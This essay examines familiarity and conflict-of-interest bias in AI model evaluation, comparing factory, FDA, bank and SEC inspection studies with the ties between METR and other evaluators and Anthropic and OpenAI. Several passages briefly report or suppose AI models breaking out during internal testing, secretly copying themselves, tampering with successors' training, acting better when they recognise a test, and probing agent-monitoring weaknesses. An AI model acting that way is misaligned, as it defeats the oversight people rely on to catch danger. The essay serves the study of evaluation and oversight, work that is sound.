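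The participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments were mostly young people playing a game for a few dollars. Nobody risked a lawsuit or a ruined career, and the agents may have kept to their earlier figures to look consistent. Moore and colleagues doubt that legal penalties would solve the problem, because penalties are remote and uncertain while a client is present and easy to imagine. They are probably right that a penalty can't correct a bias the examiner doesn't know about, but it could still make the examiner check more carefully, which their experiments didn't test.

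### Auditors who return to the same factory

Studies of real inspections can cover relationships that last for years, but they can't easily isolate the effect of familiarity, because an examiner who returns to a site usually differs from a new one in other ways too.

Western brands pay for "social audits" of the factories that supply them, to check for abuses such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-regarded standard, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies to analyse 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

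The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between good and bad factories would not distort the result. They also accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The auditing company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so how well auditors got on with managers should not have affected the assignments.

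The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audit teams recorded 4% fewer, or about 0.3 of a violation, when at least one member had audited the factory before, a difference that mostly reflects familiarity. They recorded 8% fewer, or about 0.6, when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, which mostly reflects dependence on the payer. In this setting, who paid mattered about twice as much as whether an auditor had been there before. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also found that payment matters.

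Both effects are modest, and other features of the team mattered as much. Teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two more courses would roughly offset having a returning auditor.

Short and colleagues say they cannot identify why returning auditors record fewer violations. The auditors may have grown friendly with the managers or, in some places, accepted bribes from them. They may also have looked mainly where they found problems last time and missed new ones elsewhere. This mistake would come from familiarity with the building more than with the people in it, so even an auditor who disliked the managers could make it. A more favourable explanation is that auditors who know a factory can tell which faults are dangerous and don't record the rest. The study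 can't rule this out because it counted violations and didn't measure how safe the factories were.

### Inspectors who return to the same plant

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, dealt with that last problem by looking at what happened after the inspection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects medical device plants every two years. If a plant later has to recall a faulty device, the inspection may have missed something. Recalls are also much harder to manipulate than a count of violations.

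The researchers matched 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants with 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) reports that a good grade on an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a poor grade did. When the same investigator came back, the grade no longer predicted recalls. The risk of a recall also rose, whatever the grade, by 21% after an investigator's second visit to a plant and by 57% after the third, compared with the first.

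An appendix by Ball and colleagues shows that repeat visits had no detectable effect on the odds of the worst grade. Returning investigators' grades therefore looked as strict as before, at least at the bottom of the scale, but they no longer predicted later problems. If something similar happens in AI evaluation, one would have to compare an evaluator's reports with what later went wrong to detect it, since counting the harsh findings would not reveal it.

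Friendship is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an investigator on a second visit has usually been to the plant only once before, about two years earlier. Siemsen suggests that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards, because its managers have learned what this investigator looks at and can neglect everything else. This could happen even if the investigator became no more sympathetic. A developer could learn an AI evaluator's habits in the same way, and its model might then do well on the familiar tests but badly on unfamiliar ones.

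Only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain than the 21% figure. The FDA also didn't send investigators back at random. Plants making devices that need its most demanding form of approval received more repeat visits, and such devices may lead to more recalls anyway. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and many other differences between plants, and found that a plant's previous grade didn't predict whether the same investigator would return. A hidden cause is therefore less likely, but still possible. They estimate that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. This estimate assumes that the repeat visits caused the extra recalls.

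Another result in the appendix complicates the case against familiarity. About a quarter of the repeat visits took place after a different investigator had inspected the plant in between. These visits were associated with a recall risk roughly 40% lower, while back-to-back visits by the same person were associated with a higher one. Perhaps an investigator who knows the plant is useful as long as someone else has inspected it recently. This is only a promising lead, because there were only 423 such visits.

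### Two supervisors for one bank

State and federal examiners take turns supervising many US banks. They switch every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size, on a schedule the bank can't influence. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). This is unusually close to an experiment in which two kinds of examiner judge the same bank.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state supervisors did. Ratings rarely change, so this gap is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, while the state supervisors who followed them were more likely to raise a rating again. The gap was widest for management quality, probably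 the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

The leniency appears to have done harm. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, and a wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted that it would get into serious trouble. Alternating between supervisors also weakened supervision. In the 1990s many banks moved from state and federal supervision at the same time to alternating between the two, and their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Bringing in a new examiner therefore does not in itself help if the new one is more lenient than the old.

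Agarwal and colleagues found better explanations for state supervisors' leniency than their closeness to the banks. The gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state supervisors were trying to protect jobs and lending in a weak economy. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were less lenient. States whose examiners often went on to jobs in private finance were, if anything, stricter. A 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed regulatory capture among the possible causes, but the published version reports no support for explanations based on the regulators' self-interest.

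This study is weak evidence that personal familiarity makes examiners lenient, since it didn't measure who knew whom. It is much better evidence that a broader kind of sympathy does. The state supervisors cared about what a harsh rating would do to their own community, and they were softest in bad times, when a problem bank most needed correcting. They may not have thought of this as a bias, because protecting local jobs is a legitimate aim. Similarly, an AI evaluator that believes a relatively careful developer ought to stay ahead of careless rivals may hesitate to publish something that would set that developer back, whether or not it knows anyone there.

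### Lawyers who later changed sides

The best-known evidence against the usual suspicion of leniency comes from the SEC, whose lawyers often leave for private law firms that defend companies against it. Critics have long assumed that these lawyers go easy on those companies before they leave. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) compare this view with a rival theory. A law firm that hires for connections will want a friend of the industry, but one that hires for skill will want the lawyer who won the biggest cases, which would give an ambitious SEC lawyer a reason to be tough.

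Researchers traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by how much money the SEC recovered, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later moved to firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher while at the agency. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialisation had recovered 28% more money than those who joined a firm in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. A smaller set of data on lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms showed no systematic difference between them and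 their colleagues.

Some evidence suggested the opposite. Lawyers heading for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they were based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Connections might be worth more than skill in both situations, so each theory may be right about some lawyers.

A larger problem is that the study only looks at cases after the SEC has filed charges. As deHaan and colleagues acknowledge, a lawyer who wanted to do a favour could do it earlier, by letting an investigation lapse, and there would be no case to study. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before the SEC filed charges. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, considered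 the limitations too great to draw meaningful conclusions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on the SEC's staff inconclusive.

Hayes's verdict seems a little harsh. The study counts against the view that anyone who hopes for an industry job will be lenient towards the industry. But there is a further reason to be cautious about applying it to AI. The SEC lawyers went to work for law firms, which lose nothing when the SEC punishes a company and may even gain, because frightened companies need good lawyers. An AI evaluator may hope for a job at the very company it is evaluating, which would be harmed by a damaging report. The company might still admire a clever finding and hire the person who made it, but it would probably be less keen on someone who had taken that finding to the newspapers. The Australian nursing-home inspectors may be a closer comparison,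 and those who hoped for an industry job tended to be more sympathetic to the industry.

### When familiarity costs more than it yields

Examiners also learn things from repeated contact that they can't learn otherwise. Managers of social auditors told Short and colleagues that auditors learn "tricks of the trade" from experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are in the factory on the day of the audit. In the study's data, teams with more years in the job recorded more violations, although each further year added less.

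An auditor who has seen many factories can use that experience at the next one, but knowledge of one particular company is harder to replace. An evaluator who knows a developer's systems can tell whether a log is incomplete or which team to ask about an odd result, while a newcomer might spend most of a short visit finding out who does what. METR and Redwood staff had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Regulators that station inspectors permanently in banks or nuclear plants have presumably decided that such knowledge is worth some risk to the inspectors' independence.

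The balance depends partly on the task. Familiarity should do little harm where software grades the answers and the evaluator publishes every score, though it could still influence whoever chooses the tests. It can affect the result more where an evaluator must decide whether a company's argument is convincing, as METR does when it reviews a risk report. The bank ratings fit this pattern, because supervisors differed most over the quality of management.

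Learning how a company works probably brings most of its benefit early on, while trust and shared assumptions can keep growing. Frontier developers are more complicated than garment factories, so familiarity with them may stay useful for longer, but nobody has measured how long. The FDA figures suggest that the useful period can be short, since a single earlier visit was enough to make an inspector's grade uninformative.

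Familiarity is also more dangerous where mistakes stay hidden. After a device recall or a bank failure, an examiner or their employer can see that the examiner was too trusting and learn from it. An AI evaluator that wrongly accepts a company's assurance about a catastrophic risk may see no sign of the error for years, during which its trust in the company will seem justified.

An evaluator with long experience of one developer is therefore useful if someone without such ties regularly examines the same evidence and can publish a different conclusion. If the evaluator is the only outsider who sees that evidence, and it mainly judges the company's own arguments, its familiarity is likely to do more harm than good. The FDA's results are consistent with this, since returning investigators did well only when a colleague had inspected the plant between their visits.

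## The ties between AI evaluators and the companies they assess

People who evaluate frontier models often know the people who build them. Some used to work together, some share a building, and one evaluator is married to a board member of OpenAI's foundation. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which publishes a good deal about its conflicts of interest. It can therefore look more closely tied to AI companies than evaluators that publish less.

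### Former colleagues, friends and neighbours

Most of the documented job moves are from developers to evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the staff and funders of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

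A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), gives two cases in which people helped evaluate a company they had worked for. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

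Past employment is probably less worrying than the hope of a future job, judging by the Australian nursing-home inspectors. But AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, and a former employee who keeps the shares has a financial stake in every later evaluation of the company.

Evaluators also have ties to one another. A METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. A second evaluator is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's blind spots, and people who have built each other's organisations may well share them.

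The most prominent family tie is the marriage between one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator was not assessing a spouse's organisation at the time, but would have a clear conflict of interest in any later work on OpenAI.

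METR discloses its staff's wider social ties and its shared premises, a research centre called Constellation. Sharing a building gives people years of casual contact, far more than the short chats in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

### Donors, free usage and a rival's investment

METR takes no funding from frontier developers but acknowledges on its home page that they have provided "access and tokens". Developers charge for usage by the token, a small unit of text. Gyges objects that tokens are the developers' main product, so an organisation that accepts them is still taking something of value, even if it refuses cash.

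The objection is correct, but the sums look small beside METR's other income. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The $400,000 of free usage for its investigation at OpenAI is less than 1% of that, so METR could presumably pay for it if a developer stopped giving it away. METR could not buy access to an unreleased model at any price, so control over access gives developers much more power over METR than free usage does.

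The donors are harder to assess. Gyges traces several connections between METR and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the main source of grants for nonprofit work on AI:

- Coefficient Giving's principal funders are investors in Anthropic.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- It funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR separated in 2023.
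- It funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which then gave METR $10 million.

Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was intended for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

A donor with a stake in Anthropic could in theory punish an evaluator for a damaging report, but it seems more likely to influence evaluations by choosing which evaluators to fund. A funder that worries most about AI escaping human control will support evaluators with the same worry, which many people at Anthropic also share. The evaluator and the company then already agree about what deserves attention, so the donor doesn't need to mention a particular report. More money from the same donors would make METR less dependent on developers, but it wouldn't make METR's assumptions more varied.

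According to Bak-Coleman, the Forum's members share a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. To show why an outsider would be suspicious, Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Bak-Coleman says the argument is about this structure and how the public will see it, not about any individual's intentions.

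Donations can also come from people who want more scrutiny of their own employer. AVERI, a think tank on AI auditing founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has accepted money from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. They may want that, but they may also own shares in those companies, and an outsider can't tell which interest is stronger.

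Goodfire, by contrast, has a tie to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the companies' public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. If the investment did influence Goodfire, its findings about OpenAI might be too harsh. The tie could also worry OpenAI commercially, because Goodfire's staff will learn things about OpenAI's models that Anthropic would like to know.

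### What the evaluators' own standard requires

In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the standard for their own independence.

AEF-1 prohibits the company whose system is being evaluated from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation. The checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

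The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) would bar embedded evaluators from receiving payment or any other reward that depends on their findings, though a developer could still pay a flat fee. It would also bar frontier developers from owning or governing the evaluator, or doing other significant business with it. These rules address evaluators' dependence on developers, and they cover friendship only through a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

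Anthropic's own definition of independence requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. On an ordinary reading of "operationally", METR would struggle to qualify, because it can't examine Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's permission.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1 with a story about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and her brother Andy, who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that a critical report would mean no further invitations, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

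The employment question is the easiest to fix. It covers only people who work for the developer while evaluating it, so it misses someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering an offer. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, treats an interest as relevant if it arose within the 48 months before submission.

AEF-1's rule on control has a similar gap, because it applies only to the company under evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control the other's evaluator without breaking the rule. An evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding but could still carry out the evaluation. American heart specialists' organisations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. They count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not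 vote on recommendations the tie affects.

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Its general duty of disclosure leaves evaluators to decide which of their relationships matter, and familiarity can distort that decision. The duty arguably covers Ann and Andy, since a sister's shares are obviously a potential conflict, but someone who thinks a friendship is harmless has no reason to list it. A specific question about friends and relatives would at least make the evaluator answer.

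Another gap, according to Bak-Coleman, is that evaluators need not disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. This would also be easy to fix, at least for large donors. At present, readers have to piece together the connections between METR's funders and AI companies themselves, as Gyges did.

An evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back has a conflict of interest that a better disclosure form can't resolve. Every evaluator with that hope has the same conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers tell one evaluator from another. Having individual staff withdraw from the work would not remove the conflict either, because the whole organisation shares the interest.

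Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, although medicine and other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades. METR's internal policy sets a better test than AEF-1's checklist. Staff describe every potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

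### A job offer during an assessment

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows how these rules work in practice. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

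METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the person never worked for Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites the case as an example of the loophole in use, but METR disclosed the talks anyway. The researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR is a better example. Bak-Coleman reports that this recent employment doesn't appear in the checklist for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

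The job talks could have influenced the assessment in several places, because it required a lot of judgement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An analyst who wanted to please Anthropic would have had many defensible choices.

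It is much less clear which choice would have pleased Anthropic. A high estimate makes the company look technically impressive shortly before it sells shares to the public. But it also suggests that dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner, which could bring unwelcome attention from regulators. So readers who wanted to correct for the conflict would not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

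A second reviewer can catch a weak argument or a convenient choice of data, but would find it harder to notice a question the first person never asked in an interview or an odd remark they didn't follow up. Taking that person off the project as soon as the talks began would have been safer, though the team had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff. The conflict also matters more than in an ordinary study because Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis.

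In the same assessment, METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a second conflict that no internal reviewer could remove.

### Gyges's case against METR

When Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he named METR as an example and cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges considers the comparison absurd. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority. Gyges gives four reasons why METR could not do the same job.

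Gyges's most serious concern is that METR is too close to Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to withdraw if the law held them to this standard. METR admits to strong social ties, which makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't establish that anyone on a particular team had such a relationship. Gyges sensibly suggests that METR find out by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

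METR is also small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a fraction of them work directly on evaluations, whereas Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's later assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, and they interviewed roughly 15 of the company's staff. A team of that size can investigate a chosen question, but it can't keep watch over a company. This limits what METR can see, though a small evaluator can still be independent. The $71 million should also allow METR to hire.

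The third reason is money. The complaint about free tokens is weak for the reasons given above. The complaint about donors is stronger, although it depends on connections two or three steps removed from Anthropic.

Finally, METR has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges writes that METR's staff will be "well aware" that Anthropic can remove them if they don't cooperate. Later events support this premise more than the others. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public, but it could not insist on finishing the work.

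Whether these premises prove that METR is no meaningful check depends on what a check has to do. If it must be able to stop the company, METR fails because it has no legal power, and it would fail even if none of its staff had ever met anyone from Anthropic. But an evaluator can also act as a check by telling the public things a company would prefer to keep quiet. METR can do some of that without legal power, and then the ties matter a great deal, because they affect what it notices and how it words its findings.

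Gyges goes further and calls Amodei's suggestion a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation. The four premises don't support that, since they would be equally true if Amodei had picked METR because few other organisations could do the work. Gyges also says "regulatory capture" is the wrong phrase because METR was never independent and never a regulator. The claim that METR was never independent is too strong, since independence is a matter of degree.

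### Doubts in the White House

Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies, according to Curi. Critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risks.

These links could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone from the movement might be lenient with a developer whose staff they know and whose aims they share. They might also exaggerate the danger of its models, because they joined the movement out of fear of AI. Gyges worries about leniency, while Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", seems at least as worried about exaggeration. Both biases could affect the same report if its writers overstated the danger of AI in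 general but trusted one company too much to manage it.

The officials have their own interests. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, and one official told Curi that companies have the most expertise. Someone who thinks METR is too close to developers should be even more doubtful about letting developers assess themselves.

Other candidates for the job have conflicts of interest too. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier developer, suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would give the work to competitors. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. That may be true, but the criticism also serves Booz Allen's commercial interest, since it sells a different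 kind of evaluation. Compared with METR, a large contractor probably has fewer friends at Anthropic but more reason to want its business.

### What the evaluators can say in reply

METR refuses developers' money, which protects it from one source of bias. Social auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them. The refusal does not protect METR from the influence of friendship or its need for access.

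AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This explains how the ties arose and means a strict ban on them would currently exclude many of the most capable evaluators. But the ties can still do harm, and the argument comes partly from companies that benefit from a friendly evaluator. The argument will also weaken as more people learn to evaluate models.

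Another reply is that METR is unusually open. Critics know about the job talks, the social ties and the shared building largely because METR wrote about them. Similarly, in its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says that the agreement was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. The Forum's letter, published later that month, says embedded evaluators should keep "full editorial control". METR's arrangement would not have met that condition, which readers can tell because METR disclosed the terms.

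Disclosing conflicts of interest lets readers be more sceptical of an evaluator, but they still cannot tell how sceptical to be. It may also hurt the more open evaluators, because those that say nothing about their staff's friendships give critics less to quote. A short list of disclosed conflicts is therefore not a reliable sign that an evaluator has few.

The best reply to concerns about these ties is that evaluators do publish findings that are unwelcome to companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also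 thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. In November, METR added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

These reviews clearly show that METR can criticise Anthropic in public, which is evidence against calling it a mouthpiece. They are weaker evidence that METR doesn't soften its criticism in subtler ways. A company can answer a complaint about its reasoning by writing a better report, which is much easier than delaying a model. METR has also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, but the companies had let its staff in to look for such weaknesses and could then repair them. A finding that stopped a company's release or lost it a large contract would be a more demanding test, though readers would still need to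 know what the evaluator had left out.

The ties therefore create a risk of leniency, but its size is unknown, and listing more marriages and grants won't help measure it. That would require comparing how evaluators with and without ties judge the same evidence. Far too few evaluations have been published for a study like the one Short and colleagues did on factories, which used thousands of audits and found a small effect when an auditor returned. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, which is too few to detect even a much larger effect.

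The most direct evidence of any effect is still METR's footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, which concerns dependence rather than familiarity.

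## Evaluators who work inside the company

METR wrote that footnote after its staff had worked on OpenAI's premises. Embedded evaluators can see more than outsiders, but the same access can keep them beside the people they are judging for weeks or months, on equipment the company owns. If closeness makes any AI evaluators less critical, it should affect embedded ones.

### What tests of a finished model miss

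Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most serious risks. Developers use new models inside the company, often long before release, and a model working against them there might secretly run copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it.

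Training can hide problems too. One question in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer notices a model cheating on tasks and trains it to stop, the model may stop cheating altogether, or only where someone is likely to notice. It could pass the same tests either way, so an evaluator would need the training records and earlier checkpoints to tell which had happened.

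Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published its argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face incident supports the argument, because OpenAI's models broke out during internal testing, a stage that a test of the final checkpoint would not have covered.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, add some practical reasons. A company can show evaluators on its premises sensitive material that it would never send elsewhere. Evaluators who notice something odd can ask the engineer who built the system about it. If something goes wrong, they can start investigating at once because they already have access and know the systems.

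They recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and cover at least how a company monitors its own AI agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned with its intentions. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would publish its plan for responding. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

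In their summary, Charnock and colleagues list the challenges as leaks of trade secrets, discoveries that could embarrass the company or get it sued, and the time assessments take. They want contracts to protect evaluators' independence, but their list doesn't include the risk that evaluators grow sympathetic to the company. Some of the precautions they suggest against leaks could make evaluators more dependent on the company, because a company that vets an evaluator's staff and supervises their work on site has more ways to discourage an unwelcome line of inquiry.

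### Seeing more and trusting more

An evaluator embedded in a company relies less on the company's word. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 from outside, it had ten working days of API access and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview with one staff member. An embedded evaluator could check some of that information against the company's records.

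But an evaluator inside the company needs the company's engineers to help it find and understand those records, so it has a daily reason to stay on good terms with them. It also has more to lose by publishing a damaging finding. An evaluator publishes such a finding only if b > qV, where b is the benefit of publishing, q is the probability of losing access as a result, and V is the value of that access. Employee-like access raises V.

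An embedded evaluator can find more dangers than an outsider even if familiarity makes it worse at recognising them. In an invented example, an outsider can see evidence of 30% of the serious dangers at a company and recognises 80% of those, so it finds 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the dangers. An embedded evaluator can see evidence of 90% but recognises only 60% of those, because it accepts more of the company's explanations. It finds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The outsider would do better only if familiarity reduced the embedded evaluator's recognition rate to below about 27%.

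Although the real figures are unknown, the calculation suggests that an embedded evaluator can lose a good deal of its scepticism and still be worth having. But finding a danger does the public little good if the company can keep it out of the report. People may also trust a report more because its authors worked inside the company, so a mistaken all-clear could do more harm than one from an evaluator with only API access.

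### The first embedded assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report*, in which it assessed whether AI agents inside several companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run on their own without permission. The exercise provided evidence about opportunity, which depends on the company's safeguards.

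The METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August worked on site but had far from full access. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for so few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR and Redwood later sent one person each to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring system, and METR reported in October that they too had found new vulnerabilities.

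A longer assessment at Anthropic, from August to October, found a difference between what the company believed and what it had published. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI in the company's own research, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure the company was, which nobody could have discovered by testing a model.

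These cases show that embedded evaluators find things that outsiders would miss, and that METR will publish some of them. They are much weaker evidence about familiarity, because the visits to OpenAI and the March exercise lasted three weeks or less, and the bonds that worry critics may take years to form. Most of the assessments were also narrow tasks that the company wanted done. It would be much harder for an evaluator to spend two years at a company and then tell it that its whole approach is unsafe.

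### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

METR's older arrangements with Anthropic gave the company a great deal of formal power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and details of method but none of its conclusions. The review was light and based only on the company's internal report.

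The terms Anthropic announced in October are better for the evaluator. Six METR employees have company desks and equipment, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its results, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions. It heavily redacted METR's assessment of research speed, although it had removed nothing from the earlier, lighter review, which it could have blocked. The heavier redactions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic behaved worse, because an evaluator that sees more secrets will have more to redact. Deeper access can therefore produce a conclusion that is better informed but harder for readers to check.

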